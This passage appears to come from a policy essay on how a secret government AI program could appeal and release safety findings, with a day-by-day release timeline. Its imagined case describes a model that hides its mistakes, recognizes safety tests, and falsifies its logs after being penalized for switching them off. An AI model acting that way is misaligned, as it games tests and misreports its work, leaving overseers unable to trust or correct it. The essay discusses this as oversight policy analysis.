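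### An appeal outside the program

If the board sided with the program, staff would still need somewhere to appeal. Congress set a useful precedent in 1992 when it created the Assassination Records Review Board for records of President Kennedy's assassination. The president nominated its five members from outside the government, and the Senate confirmed them. The law presumed that the records should be public, and an agency needed clear and convincing evidence to delay release. Only the president could overrule the review board on executive branch records, and had to do so within 30 days. The review board ordered the release of tens of thousands of records before it closed in 1998.

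Its task was easier in one respect, because most of the records were about 30 years old. Its members did not take office until April 1994, almost 18 months after the law passed. A president who disliked an AI appeals panel could leave it without enough members to act. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, another independent body, which left it without the quorum it needed for most official business.

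A panel for urgent AI findings would need members who already had clearances and could rule within about five working days. It could consist of a retired judge, an alignment researcher and a former intelligence official, with substitutes for each. The program's staff and its inspector general would need the right to appeal, since outside researchers would not know what the board had withheld. The law should also protect staff from losing their jobs or clearances for appealing.

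Congress could be a last resort. Under a 1976 resolution, the Senate Intelligence Committee can vote to disclose classified information, and the president has five days to object. If the president objects, the full Senate can decide. The Senate has apparently never used this procedure to release information over a president's objection, so staff could not rely on it.

An administration would probably resist a binding appeal more than any other term. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court described control of national security information as part of the president's constitutional power, but it also referred to cases in which Congress "specifically has provided otherwise". Letting the president overrule the panel, personally and in writing, would reduce the constitutional problem. It would also make an identifiable person responsible if the undisclosed failure later caused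 a disaster.

### One finding under all five terms

Suppose the training step in the imagined program is a final round in which developers reward a model for passing a fixed set of safety tests. The program's model hides its mistakes about a third of the time in tasks that look real. The staff first tried to fix this by penalizing the model for switching off its logs, but the model learned to falsify them instead. A second fix, which works better, uses a secret method to write large numbers of realistic tasks. Developers could also use these tasks to train more capable models.

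The outside company plans to finish its own model in 25 working days. If the program had accepted all five terms, the release might go as follows.

| Working day | Decision | What is released | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A researcher reports the failure in writing, which starts the clock | Nothing | Program staff only |
| 3 | The staff finish a one-page warning and a separate classified report | Nothing | The classification office |
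| 5 | An officer approves the failure and the test but removes the cause, because the old guide covers training methods | A warning that models can recognize safety tests, and advice to repeat tasks with and without signs of supervision | Everyone |
| 10 | The board votes to name the training step, because public papers describe it, and the program's director appeals | Nothing more yet | The outside panel receives the full file |
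| 15 | The panel upholds the board, and the president does not intervene | The name of the step and a rough failure rate | Everyone |
| 30 | Reviewers clear the detailed test, the failed fix and an experiment that reproduced the failure in an open model | A paper with the experiment's data | Everyone |
| About 130 | The board reconsiders the working fix after outside researchers publish a similar method | A description of the fix without the program's own data | Everyone |

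Officials never release the transcripts, the model's size or the computing power behind it, though a cleared panel can examine them. The company gets a useful warning on day 5 and the probable cause 10 working days later. It still has two weeks to remove the step, look for the behavior or postpone its release. If the board had waited for a monthly meeting, the company might have finished first.

The decision would be different if the program had invented the step. Other developers would not be using it, so naming it would reveal a capability secret and help almost nobody. In that case, the board should release the general warning and the test but withhold the cause. If another developer later found the same method, the board would have to reconsider quickly.

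The rival would receive everything the company received, so a board mainly worried about losing the lead could vote to withhold the cause even though all the terms had worked as intended. The terms would require officials to consider the warning promptly and give reasons, but would not specify how much the lead was worth.

A program whose existence was secret could not publish a warning under its own name. The government's AI testing center could issue the warning instead, but it could not say where the evidence came from. Developers would have to take the warning partly on trust until day 30, when they could repeat the experiment on the open model.
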